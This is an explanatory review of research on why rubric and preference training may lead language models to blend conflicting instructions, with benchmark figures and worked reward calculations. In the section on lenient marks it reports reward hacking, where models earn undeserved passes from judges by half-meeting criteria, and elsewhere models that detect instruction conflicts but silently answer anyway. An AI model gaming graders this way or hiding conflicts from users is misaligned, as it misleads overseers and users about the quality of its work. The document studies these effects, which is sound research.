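# Why preference and rubric training may favour blended answers over choosing or asking

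## Conflicting instructions and how training scores the reply

Two instructions in one request conflict when they carry equal authority and no single text can fully satisfy both. A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can follow one of them, ask the user which matters more, or write a blended answer that compromises between them. Which of these it usually does depends partly on the last stages of its training, when developers score its replies and adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Some common scoring methods may favour the blended answer.

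Equal authority matters to the definition because a ranking would settle the conflict. Many products rank a developer's instructions above a user's, but no such rule exists when both instructions come from one user in one message.

A user might ask for a report of at most 200 words that explains all ten findings of a study in full. If a full explanation of one finding takes about 150 words, the ten need about 1,500 words, but the limit allows an average of only 20 words each.

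That supposition is needed to make the conflict clear. "In full" sets no word count, so without the supposed figure of 150, somebody could claim that twenty well-chosen words per finding are enough. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had annotators rewrite any conflict that was open to argument in *ConInstruct*, a benchmark of requests with contradictory constraints. A request for a "brief" email of 150 to 200 words did not qualify as a clear conflict, because "brief" sets no word count either. One that did qualify asks for an email of exactly five sentences that also contains at least ten.

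### Five replies to one request

| Reply | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| Choosing the word limit | 200 words, with most of the findings dropped |
| Choosing completeness | 1,500 words, with all ten findings explained |
| Blended answer | 450 words, about 45 on each finding |
| Separate versions | A 200-word summary and a 1,500-word report, side by side in one reply |
| Asking | A question about whether the limit or the full explanations should prevail, and no report yet |

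Choosing means meeting one instruction in full and dropping the other, whether or not the model tells the user. The blended answer meets neither, because at 450 words it is more than twice the limit and gives each finding less than a third of the space it needs, but a reader could fairly say that it partly meets both.

These kinds of reply follow *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of opposed personas with equal standing, such as a buyer who wants the lowest price and a seller who wants the highest, and had another language model label the form of each response. Their "dominance" label corresponds to choosing, and it applies even if the response briefly mentions the other persona. "Compromise" is a single integrated position, and "separation" keeps the two sides apart. "Refusal" covers both declining to answer and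 asking the user which persona to follow, as long as the response contains no real answer. That grouping is inconvenient here because only asking invites the user to settle the conflict.

A compromise in this scheme can lean toward one persona. Lee and colleagues scored the direction of each response separately, on a five-point scale from one persona to the other. In the running example, a 250-word report with ten clipped findings and a 1,200-word report with ten slightly trimmed ones would both be blends, leaning opposite ways. Judges sometimes disagree about what counts as a blend, so any count of blended answers is somewhat uncertain. When Lee and colleagues compared five judge models on the same 120 responses, average agreement was 0.62 on the form of the reply and 0.84 on its direction, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

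He and colleagues sort replies by what the model tells the user. A model may answer without mentioning the conflict, point it out and ask for clarification, or point it out and resolve it alone; a fourth label covers refusals for unrelated reasons. These labels don't match the categories in the table above. For example, a model that writes a 450-word report may or may not tell the user that it exceeds the limit. The labels can therefore measure how often models ask, but they can't separate blending from choosing. He and colleagues rank asking as the best of the four behaviours because it leaves the decision with the user. That seems right for a long or consequential job, but for a short report, many users would probably rather see a draft.

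Blending is different from hedging, which means adding qualifications or staying vague. The 450-word report could blend the two instructions using only flat assertions, while a 200-word report on a single finding would be a choice even if it were so full of caveats that it committed to nothing. Evidence that training makes models vaguer is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it makes them blend. The two sometimes coincide, as in a persona pair from *Silent Arbitration* in which one assistant is told never to hedge and the other to be cautious above all. A middle position between those two is likely to contain some hedging.

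### Contradictory requests and unclear ones

Much of the research on when models ask questions uses unclear requests rather than contradictory ones. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe two kinds of unclear request in *LHAW*, a method for removing information from well-specified tasks. A semantically ambiguous request has several valid readings, each with its own complete answer. An underspecified request lacks a fact needed to do the job, such as which dataset to use or which team should get the report. The user in the running example has said exactly what she wants and left nothing out, but her instructions cannot all be followed.

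*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) defines a question as ambiguous if it has valid answers that cannot all hold under one reading of it. For example, the capital of Georgia is Tbilisi or Atlanta, depending on which Georgia the user means. This can be confused with a conflict between instructions, but the user has given only one instruction, and the conflict is between the possible answers.

Guessing helps more when a request is ambiguous than when its instructions conflict. A model that guesses which Georgia the user meant has a decent chance of satisfying her completely. In the ten-findings example, no guess can fully satisfy her, though guessing which instruction she would rather give up can limit her disappointment. There is also no answer halfway between Tbilisi and Atlanta, so an experiment built on such questions gives a model little opportunity to blend.

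Two recent schemes for classifying how models handle ambiguity or missing information have no category for blended answers. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) sorts responses to ambiguous questions into direct answers, refusals and clarifying questions. It finds that models mostly answer directly, even where they can identify the ambiguity when told to look for it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studies deep research agents, which gather material and write long reports. It distinguishes agents that ask, agents that state an assumption and proceed, and agents that show no sign of having noticed a gap. Stating an assumption is the category closest to choosing openly. Results of this kind are therefore useful for comparing answering with asking, but they provide almost no evidence on whether models blend or choose.

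### Training on preferences

Preference training starts from a model that can already follow instructions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Raters compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, usually adapted from the first model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single score. Each training adjustment raises the preferred reply's score relative to the other's. The reward model's predictions about which reply a rater would prefer depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them.

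In the last step, the language model writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the same kind of pairs, using a method called direct preference optimization.

Preference training discards much of the information in a rater's judgement. If a rater prefers the 450-word blend to the 200-word report, the record shows that the blend won but usually not by how much. Lambert explains that most developers reduce graded ratings to a winner and a loser. Meta used the size of the preference when it trained its Llama 2 models but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. The standard reward model also receives no input that identifies the rater. Someone who needs the report to fit on a slide and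 someone who needs it for an audit file may give opposite verdicts on the same pair of replies, and the reward model has to fit both verdicts with one number per reply.

Developers now use language models for much of the rating because they are cheaper than people. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs around a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are biased but not very noisy. If an AI rater favoured blended replies, that bias would affect the whole dataset, and collecting more labels from it would not average the bias out.

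### Training on rubrics

Rubric training replaces the overall verdict with a checklist. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked with questions in medicine and science whose answers cannot be checked automatically. For each prompt, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria, usually working from a reference answer, and marked each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Another language model, the judge, then checked each reply against the criteria.

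Researchers at Scale AI tried two ways of turning a judge's assessment of a reply into a reward. In the first, the judge decides separately whether the reply meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. An essential criterion counted 1.0 and an optional one 0.3. This scoring is additive, so a reply can fail one criterion and still do well by meeting others. In the second, the judge sees the whole checklist at once and gives the reply a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating produced stronger models overall, which the researchers took as a reason to trust a capable judge over a fixed formula. However, it also makes the incentive harder to determine, because the reward for half-meeting a request depends on how the judge weighs the criteria. With separate checks, that reward can be calculated from the weights.

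A rubric for the running example might contain one item for the word limit and one for each finding, or it might instead have a single item requiring that the report explain all ten. Both rubrics describe the same request, but the 450-word blend could score very differently under each. Its score could also change greatly depending on whether the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts or graded credit, where an item may be marked as partly met. Gunjal and colleagues used yes-or-no verdicts for their separate checks and noted that the method extends to graded ones. Some rubrics also mark certain items as more than ordinary preferences. Lambert reproduces one for a prompt about museum artifacts in which the requirement of exactly five artifacts is tagged "Hard Rule".

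A procedure called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then uses the scores to update the model. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 replies to each prompt from the model in training. GRPO compares each reply's score with the group's average, then makes above-average replies more likely and below-average ones less likely. Whether a mediocre blend becomes more or less likely therefore depends on how good the other 15 replies are.

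Sampling also limits what this kind of training can strengthen directly, because a behaviour has to appear occasionally to be scored. If none of the sixteen replies to the running example asks a question, that group contains no score for asking, and even a generous reward for questions would have no effect there.

### Three proposed causes

One proposed cause of blending is partial credit. When a score adds up separate criteria, a blended answer can earn some points for both instructions, while an answer that follows only one loses the points for the other. A second proposed cause is averaging. When raters disagree about which instruction matters, a reward model that gives each reply a single number may score the compromise above either camp's favourite. The third is a penalty for asking. If graders mark down questions and refusals, training pushes the model to answer even where a question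 would serve the user better.

Partial credit and averaging could explain why a model blends conflicting instructions rather than choosing between them. A penalty for asking could explain why it answers instead of asking, but not why the answer is a blend. A model trained to avoid questions could return the 200-word report every time and never blend. Observing that a model seldom asks therefore doesn't show why it blends.

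The proposals overlap in places. A checklist that lists only the features of a finished report gives a question no points, so rubric scoring can discourage asking even if nobody meant to penalise questions. Partial credit does not easily explain why a blend would score better than separate versions, which contain ten full explanations as well as a summary of the right length. A checklist offers no obvious reason to prefer the blend unless the judge applies the 200-word limit, or some preference for short replies, to everything the user receives.

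Asking also has drawbacks outside training. Pu and colleagues name three for agents on long tasks: a question interrupts somebody, it delays the work until a reply comes, and too many questions wear down the user's trust. In their account, an ideal agent asks when the value of the information outweighs these drawbacks. A well-designed score should therefore produce some reluctance to ask. A low rate of asking counts against the training only if the model left out questions that were worth asking.

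## How often models blend, choose or ask

Experiments with several kinds of request show that language models usually answer conflicting instructions without telling the user about the conflict. They provide much less evidence that the answer is usually a blend. Only Lee and colleagues counted blends as a share of all replies, and the models they tested took one side more often than they compromised.

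### Opposed personas

Lee and colleagues built eight pairs of personas from published datasets and questionnaires. Besides the buyer and the seller, the pairs include a risk-taker and a risk-avoider, a conservative and a progressive, and an analyst who reports every figure paired with an explainer who leaves figures out. They put both personas in a pair into one system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. They then gave 20 ordinary tasks per pair to five models: Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Half of the tasks favoured one persona and half the other, so an imbalance in the tasks could not explain why a model leaned towards one persona.

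One persona dominated 45% of the replies. Another 30% were compromises, and 23% kept the two sides separate. The remaining 2% were refusals or questions to the user, so these models asked at most about 2% of the time.

The rate of compromise varied widely between pairs. Each pair produced about 1,800 replies (20 tasks, five models, three wordings, two orders and three repeats), so dividing the published counts by 1,800 gives rough rates.

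| Personas | Compromises | Approximate share of replies | Compromises at the midpoint | Compromises leaning each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative, plain | 954 | 53% | 53% | 2% quantitative, 45% plain |
| Helpful, cautious | 752 | 42% | 66% | 15% helpful, 19% cautious |
| Risk-seeking, risk-averse | 660 | 37% | 75% | 22% risk-seeking, 3% risk-averse |
| Affirming, challenging | 637 | 35% | 72% | 17% affirming, 11% challenging |
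| Conservative, progressive | 493 | 27% | 76% | 3% conservative, 21% progressive |
| Introvert, extravert | 434 | 24% | 76% | 12% each |
| Deontologist, utilitarian | 282 | 16% | 46% | 22% deontologist, 32% utilitarian |
| Buyer, seller | 136 | 8% | 30% | 62% buyer, 7% seller |

The pair with the most compromises, the analyst and the explainer, is also the most like the request for a 200-word report on ten findings. The analyst would keep a caveat even if it made the text hard to follow, while the explainer puts clarity before completeness. A writer can easily compromise between them by keeping some figures and cutting others. Moral dilemmas offer less middle ground because the person facing one usually either acts or doesn't.

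The availability of a middle option can't be the whole explanation, though. A price is easy to split, yet the models compromised least in the conflict between buyer and seller. They took the buyer's side in 48% of those replies and the seller's in 14%. Perhaps a negotiation pushes a model to act for one party. The same five models, with the same training, compromised in 8% of replies on one conflict and 53% on another. That range doesn't fit a theory that training makes models blend everything.

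Many of the compromises were also partly choices: across all pairs, 35% of them sat closer to one persona than to the other. If only the rest count as true blends, the overall rate drops from 30% of all replies to about 20%. The lean was strongest between buyer and seller, but the analyst and explainer are the more useful example because Lee and colleagues could check the lean by counting digits. Models playing only the analyst wrote 12 to 19 digits per 100 words, and models playing only the explainer wrote fewer than three. Many replies written under both personas contained far fewer figures than the analyst's. For the ten-findings report, the equivalent would be a blend much closer to 200 words than to 1,500.

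The wording of the prompt also changed the results. One version told the model that it was both personas and asked it to reply "as this single person". Another described each persona in turn and asked for an answer from a "single, combined identity". A third ran the two descriptions together without naming either persona. Describing the personas in turn made separation more common, while leaving out the names made dominance more common. On average, about 28% of replies would need a different label to make one version's results match another's, compared with 3% for simple paraphrases of a single version. For the introvert and extravert, the difference between versions was 61%. The average lean toward one persona or the other changed much less.

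All three versions give the model the role of one person, which may itself encourage a single integrated position. They may also discourage questions, since the model would have to step out of character to point out that the role makes no sense. A user who wants a report that is both short and complete hasn't assigned such a role, so the 30% and 2% figures don't transfer directly to her request.

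### Contradictory constraints

*ConInstruct* is closer to her situation. He and colleagues started with 100 short requests for things like emails, stories and travel plans. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, expanded each one with requirements about content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. It then wrote new requirements that contradicted the existing ones, and annotators corrected its work. The researchers added the contradictory requirements to the end of requests that already averaged 139 words, so a model had to detect the conflict among many requirements that it could meet.

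When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released by Anthropic in 2025, did best of the six models tested, mentioning the conflict in 45% of cases. It asked the user what to do in 36% and resolved the conflict itself in 9%. The Claude models also acknowledged conflicts more often when a request contained more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 32% of replies to requests with one or two conflicts and 64% of replies to requests with five or six.

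These labels don't show whether the silent answers were blends. He and colleagues ran a follow-up on requests with a single conflict, in which GPT-4o judged whether each reply fully met the original requirement, the new one or neither. A requirement was more likely to be met if it came later in the request. Order had no such general effect on the persona pairs, where 52.5% of the replies that favoured one persona favoured the first. A blend would fall under "neither", but the researchers give no separate rate for that category.

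The follow-up also used conflicts that leave little room for blending. They concerned content, keywords and phrases, and a travel plan, for example, either mentions national parks or doesn't. Conflicts over length would have tested blending better, because a model asked for both exactly five sentences and at least ten might write seven. Even then, the seven sentences could be a compromise or a miscount, since models missed length requirements more often than any other kind when the request contained no conflict.

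### Merged instructions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found clearer examples of blending in *IHEval*, though in a setting where one instruction outranks the other. Typically, the system message sets one task and the user asks for a different one. The model should follow the system message, so every blend counts as an error.

Some of these blends are strange outputs that nobody had asked for. In one test, the system message asked for a list of the verbs in the user's text, and the user asked for a Spanish translation. Some models listed the verbs in Spanish, and these responses made up 11% of the errors on that test. In another test, the system message asked for a Spanish translation of a maths problem, and the user asked for its solution. A fifth of the errors on that test were solutions written in Spanish.

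A more ordinary example comes from a formatting test in which the system message required at least five sections with asterisks around their names, while the user wanted no more than three sections with names in square brackets. One kind of merged reply had five sections with names in square brackets. It followed part of each instruction exactly and ignored the rest, unlike a 450-word report, which falls between two word counts.

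Across the six models in this analysis, replies that partly followed both instructions made up 10% of errors on formatting rules, 10% on language tasks such as translation, and 2% on tasks that used outside tools. Models chose the wrong instruction in 87% of errors on formatting rules and 61% on language tasks. In another 9% of errors on language tasks, models carried out both instructions in turn, which resembles giving separate versions.

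The percentages are shares of errors, not of all replies. The models' average score on the formatting tests was about one-third. If about two-thirds of their replies were errors, blends made up roughly 7% of all replies. That is well below the 30% in *Silent Arbitration*, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to draw conclusions from the gap. A ranking gives the model a reason to choose. Some of the tasks were also compatible, since a model could both translate a passage and list its verbs unless the instructions forbade extra text.

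Zhang and colleagues suspect that models merge instructions because they misread them as compatible. If so, some blended answers are comprehension errors. *IHEval* provides little evidence about clarifying questions. Its scoring discourages them, on the grounds that they give the user the same standing as the developer, and it does not list them as a separate error type.

### Recognising a conflict and mentioning it

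Models often identify a conflict when asked about it but fail to mention it while doing the task. When Lee and colleagues asked their five models directly whether each pair of personas could be satisfied together, the models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of answers. In replies to ordinary tasks, they called the personas incompatible only 22% of the time. Another 36% of replies mentioned some tension, and 42% mentioned none. The gap was widest for Llama 3.1 8B, which acknowledged nearly every conflict when asked and rarely did so otherwise.

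The question itself may account for part of this gap. Asking whether two roles are compatible suggests that they might not be, and Lee and colleagues asked only about opposed pairs. Without compatible pairs for comparison, it's hard to know how much of the 72% reflects recognition of the conflict rather than a tendency to agree that there is a problem.

Su and Cardie asked ten models to judge whether each of 1,000 questions was ambiguous. GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions but also 62% of the clear ones. It could tell the two apart somewhat, but much less well than the 80% alone suggests.

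*ConInstruct* avoids this problem because half or slightly more of the requests in its detection test contain no conflicts. The researchers scored models with F1, which falls when a model misses conflicts or raises false alarms. A model that reported a conflict in every request would score about 67, so Gemini 1.5 Flash's score of 67.1 is no evidence that it could detect conflicts. GPT-4o scored 84.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3, both clearly above that baseline. The gap is therefore real for GPT-4o, which could usually detect a conflict if asked but almost never mentioned one otherwise.

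A simple instruction can get models to ask about most conflicts, but it also makes them ask when there is no conflict. When He and colleagues told GPT-4o to check for conflicts and ask about any it found, it asked in 96% of the requests that contained one, up from 1%. It also raised imaginary conflicts in 40% of the requests that contained none. Claude 3.5 Haiku did somewhat better overall, with rates of 84% and 22%. Reluctance to ask may therefore both spare users many needless questions and hide some conflicts from them.

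Models seldom ask about ambiguous questions either. When Su and Cardie gave models only the questions, the models asked for clarification on between 0.2% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 4.9% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of the ambiguous ones. Haiku also asked for clarification on 5.4% of the clear questions, so its requests may have had little to do with ambiguity. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages halved Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions. The passages often helped models answer, but they couldn't show which meaning the user had in mind. Su and Cardie attribute the low rates to training that rewards direct answers, though their experiment didn't test that explanation.

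### How far to trust the counts

Most of these counts depend on language models acting as judges, and some labels vary more between judges than others. Lee and colleagues used DeepSeek-v3.2 as their main judge, then had GLM-5.2 relabel the replies. The shares barely changed, with dominance at 47% and compromise at 29%. However, GLM-5.2 placed 54% of compromises off the midpoint, compared with 35% for the main judge, so whether most compromises count as balanced depends on the judge. A less typical judge might have changed the shares too. On a shared sample of 120 replies, Mistral Large labelled 47% as separation, while the other four judges ranged from 18% to 24%.

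In *ConInstruct*, the choice of judge affected the measured rate of silent answers more than the rate of asking. GPT-4o labelled 72% of a sample of Claude 3.5 Haiku replies as silent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 54% as silent. Nearly all of the difference came from replies that Gemini labelled as acknowledging and resolving the conflict. The two judges put the rate of asking at 11% and 9%. Their closer agreement on asking makes sense, because a question that stops the work is easy to spot, while a brief remark about a conflict can be hard to tell from an ordinary introduction. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of the Haiku replies and with Gemini on 82%, so 72% is probably closer to the true rate of silence.

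Su and Cardie's labels are inconsistent with each other. Their judge, GPT-5 nano, labelled GPT-4.1 as answering 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, asking for clarification on 0.3% and refusing none. Almost all replies should therefore count as answers with no question or refusal attached, but the judge put only 91.7% in that category. Even if the judge missed a question in every unexplained reply, GPT-4.1 would have asked about 8% of the time. The main finding still holds, but the percentages are not reliable to the decimal place.

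Some labelling schemes don't count blends separately. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of incompatible constraints and labelled each reply by whether it obeyed the higher-ranking constraint, the lower-ranking one or neither. When the constraints required different languages, a reply that mixed them counted as "neither", as did a reply that ignored both constraints. These labels can measure obedience, but they can't distinguish a compromise from a failure to follow either constraint.

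For some conflicts, researchers can avoid judges by measuring the replies directly. In the bargaining tasks, Lee and colleagues divided each counter-offer by the asking price. Models playing only the buyer offered 58% to 74% of the asking price on average, and those playing only the seller asked for 84% to 96% when they made a counter-offer. A combined reply at 79% would fall between the two groups, however a judge labelled it. For the ten-findings report, a researcher could similarly count the words and check how much of each finding the report explains.

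Another limit is that none of these experiments tested a flagship model released in 2026. The newest model that Lee and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is a small one, and the newest in *ConInstruct* is Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a request contained one or two conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged them 45% of the time, compared with 32% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two models from one developer are too few to establish a trend, but the difference is reason enough not to assume that current models behave like GPT-4o, which almost never acknowledged conflicts.

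## Working out which reply a grading rule pays most

Anyone who knows a grading rule can work out what it rewards before training starts by listing the replies a model might give, marking each one on every criterion, combining the marks as the rule does, and comparing the totals. In the running example below, the marks are assumed and the totals are calculated from them, not measured in an experiment.

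### The weighted sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training that concentrates on medical advice, gives the usual formula for additive scoring:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

Here s is the judge's mark on a criterion, from 0 to 1, and w is that criterion's weight. Criteria that describe something to avoid have negative weights, which count in the numerator but not the denominator. Totals below 0 become 0.

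Suppose the rubric for the ten-findings report gives equal weight to two criteria, that the report has at most 200 words and that it explains all ten findings in full. The reward is the average of the two scores. A reply that follows only one instruction scores 1 on that criterion and 0 on the other, so its reward is 0.50. A blended reply that scores *a* on the first criterion and *b* on the second has a reward of (*a* + *b*)/2, so it beats choosing only when *a* + *b* is greater than 1.

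| Grading rule | Choosing | Blended answer | Separate versions | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient graded marks on both criteria | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Hard word limit, graded completeness | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Strict yes-or-no marks on both | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Yes-or-no marks, judge only looks for each version | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, a lenient judge gives the 450-word blend 0.7 on each criterion. In the second, a program counts the words and gives 0 for length, while the judge still gives 0.7 for completeness. In the third, the blend fails both criteria and scores 0. Additive scoring therefore favours blending only if the judge gives more than half marks, on average, for criteria that the reply doesn't fully meet.

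"Partial credit" can mean credit for partly meeting each criterion or for fully meeting some of them. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) uses the share of required criteria met as its reward and describes this as credit for partially satisfying them. Each criterion is scored 0 or 1, so a reply earns credit only for the criteria it fully meets. When two criteria conflict, this favours a reply that fully meets one over a blend that only partly meets both.

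### How lenient real marks are

Word limits are often strict. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) and *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) both check length with a program and use a language model to judge matters such as tone. A blend that scores 0 for length can at best tie with choosing, even with full marks for completeness. Both papers also criticise averaged scores because very different replies can receive the same one. In the running example, the 200-word report and the 1,500-word report both score 0.50, so the reward favours neither.

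A limit isn't always strict when a program checks it, though. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a judge mark each checklist item from 0 to 100 and averaged 25 of these marks. Where a program could also check the item, they averaged its result, 0 or 100, with the judge's mark. If the judge gave the blend 70 for length and the program gave 0, the combined mark would be 35. With 70 for completeness, the blend would score 52.5 overall, just ahead of 50 for choosing. Even that small lead could matter, because the method trains the model on which of two replies scored higher, not on the size of the gap.

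Yes-or-no marks can also be more lenient than they look. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared training judges with a panel of three stronger models. On science answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed a criterion in 19.8% of all checks, compared with 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI. The researchers also classified 53,447 undeserved passes from their training runs. In 36% of them, the reply met only some parts of a multi-part criterion, for example by giving fewer items than required.

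With a yes-or-no judge, the average mark for a half-met criterion is the chance that the judge passes it. A blend scores higher than a reply that fully meets one criterion and misses the other only if its chances of passing the two add up to more than 1. The error rates above are far too low for that, but they cover all checks, including those on criteria that a reply clearly met or missed. The rate for half-met criteria is probably higher.

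Developers can measure these marks instead of guessing them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited answers that a model gave to 300 clinical cases before rubric training, and recorded how each type of edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale. Paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning added 1.1 points under additive scoring, a rough indication of the judge's noise. Partly meeting a criterion added 2.2 points. The medical rubrics had roughly 30 criteria, so fully meeting one should be worth about 3 points. After subtracting the effect of paraphrasing, partly meeting one earned about a third of that. This estimate is crude, since criteria can overlap or carry different weights, but it is below the half marks that a blend needs.

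Scoring was not noticeably more generous in a variant that gave groups of criteria graded marks from 0 to 3, where the same edit added 1.8 points and a paraphrase added 1.5. A similar test for conflicting instructions would use the real judge to score all five replies in the running example, and paraphrases of each, several times.

### Weights, divided criteria and gates

The threshold of 1 assumes that the two criteria have equal weight and that a reply that chooses scores exactly 1 on one and 0 on the other. Changing the weights can reverse the result. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0 and optional ones 0.3. With one criterion of each kind, a reply that meets only the essential one scores 1.0/1.3, or 0.77, which is higher than the lenient blend's score, still 0.70.

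Splitting an instruction into several criteria has a similar effect. If the rubric has one item for the word limit and one for fully explaining each of the ten findings, the 1,500-word report meets ten of eleven items and scores 0.91. The blend scores 0.70 if it gets 0.7 on every item. But if each finding only has to be mentioned, a 200-word report with twenty words on each could pass all eleven items. The rubric would then no longer contain the conflict, but the user still wouldn't have the full explanations she asked for.

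Even criteria with equal weights can still differ in influence. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between a judge's average mark for replies that meet a criterion and its average mark for those that don't. With perfect yes-or-no judging, the gap would be 1. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, it averaged 0.71 and varied considerably between criteria.

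Suppose a judge gives 0.8 for completeness when a report is complete and 0.4 when it isn't, but gives either 1 or 0 for length. Choosing the word limit then averages 0.70 and choosing completeness averages 0.40. A blend beats 0.70 only if its two marks add up to more than 1.4. In general, a blend's total must exceed the total for the better choice, including any marks that choice gets for the instruction it drops.

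Some rules favour an uneven compromise. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. If both conflicting instructions are essential, a blend that scores 0.7 on each gets zero, and so does a reply that fully meets one and scores 0 on the other. But a 200-word report that scores 1 for length and 0.5 for completeness gets 0.75. This rule would push a model towards fully meeting one instruction and meeting the other as far as possible.

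### When the grader may care about only one instruction

The same inequality applies, with probabilities in place of weights, if each grader cares about only one instruction and the model can't tell which. Let *p* be the probability that the grader cares about the word limit. Choosing the limit scores *p* on average, choosing completeness scores 1 − *p*, and the blend scores *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. At *p* = 0.5, the blend again scores highest only if *a* + *b* is greater than 1.

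If both graders give the blend 0.7, it scores highest whenever *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7. At *p* = 0.8, choosing the limit scores 0.80 and the blend scores 0.70. Uncertainty therefore favours blending only when near misses score well and neither instruction is much more likely to matter than the other. If graders who care about length reject everything over 200 words, the blend never scores highest, whatever the value of *p*.

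### Separate versions

A reply with a 200-word summary followed by a 1,500-word report scores 1.00 if the judge only checks that each version is present. It scores higher than choosing one version, and higher even than the leniently marked blend. If the word limit covers the whole reply, the reply fails it at 1,700 words and the score falls to 0.50.

A general penalty for long replies might not change this. The penalty in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applies only above 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words. A third criterion of equal weight, requiring a single report, would have more effect. If the judge checks only whether each version is present, separate versions and choosing one would both score 0.67, while a blend given 0.7 for each version would score 0.80. Lenient marks are therefore most likely to favour blending if the rubric also discourages separate versions.

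### All-or-nothing scoring

*AdvancedIF* (2025), a benchmark with an accompanying training method, gives a reply a reward of 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. When two criteria can't both be met, every reply gets 0, so the reward doesn't show which reply was better.

GRPO compares replies to the same prompt, so when they all get the same reward, the reward doesn't change the model. Every reply's difference from the group's average is 0. GRPO normally divides that difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary, but this is also 0, so standard GRPO skips the division and sets the result to 0. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward-driven part of the update then vanishes, leaving only any separate penalty for drifting from a reference model. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reaches the same conclusion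 for prompts on which every attempt fails.

Identical rewards are common even when the criteria are compatible. In one experiment, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each medical checklist into a single requirement, and in 63% to 66% of groups, all eight replies received the same reward. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several remedies. One, DAPO, draws new replies when a group's rewards are identical, but no new reply can satisfy two instructions that can't both be followed. Another, RL-ZVP, takes a training signal from the model's uncertainty about individual tokens, which wouldn't show which instruction the user would rather keep.

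In practice, a judge's mistakes could break the tie. If the judge wrongly passes one reply in a group of sixteen, that reply gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. GRPO then scores that reply 3.9 standard deviations above the group average and each of the others 0.26 below it. If blends are the replies most likely to pass by mistake, training would reinforce blending even under an all-or-nothing rule. A reply that gives separate versions could also get the full reward if the judge only checks that each version is present.

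*AdvancedIF* also tested a reward that averages all-or-nothing and additive scoring, but this doesn't remove the blend's advantage on impossible pairs. The all-or-nothing half is always 0 for these pairs, so the lenient blend scores 0.35 and choosing scores 0.25. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the halving, so the blend keeps the same relative advantage as under additive scoring alone.

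Developers may also remove such conflicts before training. The annotators for *AdvancedIF* avoided prompts with ambiguous intentions, which may have excluded some contradictory requests too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses a language model to rewrite medical rubrics and instructs it to resolve criteria that reward mutually exclusive answers by stating the correct position. If a rewritten rubric kept only the word limit, the 200-word report would get full marks and there would be no reason to write the blend.

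### When asking pays

If the grader scores only the first reply, a question usually scores close to zero because it contains no report. A crude word counter could still pass a twenty-word question as being under 200 words, giving it 0.50, the same score as choosing. Wording the criterion as "the report has at most 200 words" should prevent this, since there is no report to count.

If grading covers the whole conversation, a question can earn its reward later. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, have an assistant ask only when the expected value of acting after the user's answer, minus the costs of the question and answer, exceeds the value of acting now. Let *v* be the expected score of the later report, *u* the score of the best immediate reply, and *c* the total cost of asking, including the delay. Asking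 pays when:

v − c > u

Asking therefore scores higher than replying immediately only if the penalty for asking is less than v − u, the expected score of the later report minus the score of the best immediate reply. Suppose the user's answer settles the conflict and the later report scores 1.00. If the best immediate reply is a choice that scores 0.50, the penalty must be below 0.50. If a lenient judge would give a blend 0.70, the penalty must be below 0.30. If the later report is expected to score only 0.90, those limits fall to 0.40 and 0.20. Lenient marks for blends also make asking less worthwhile.

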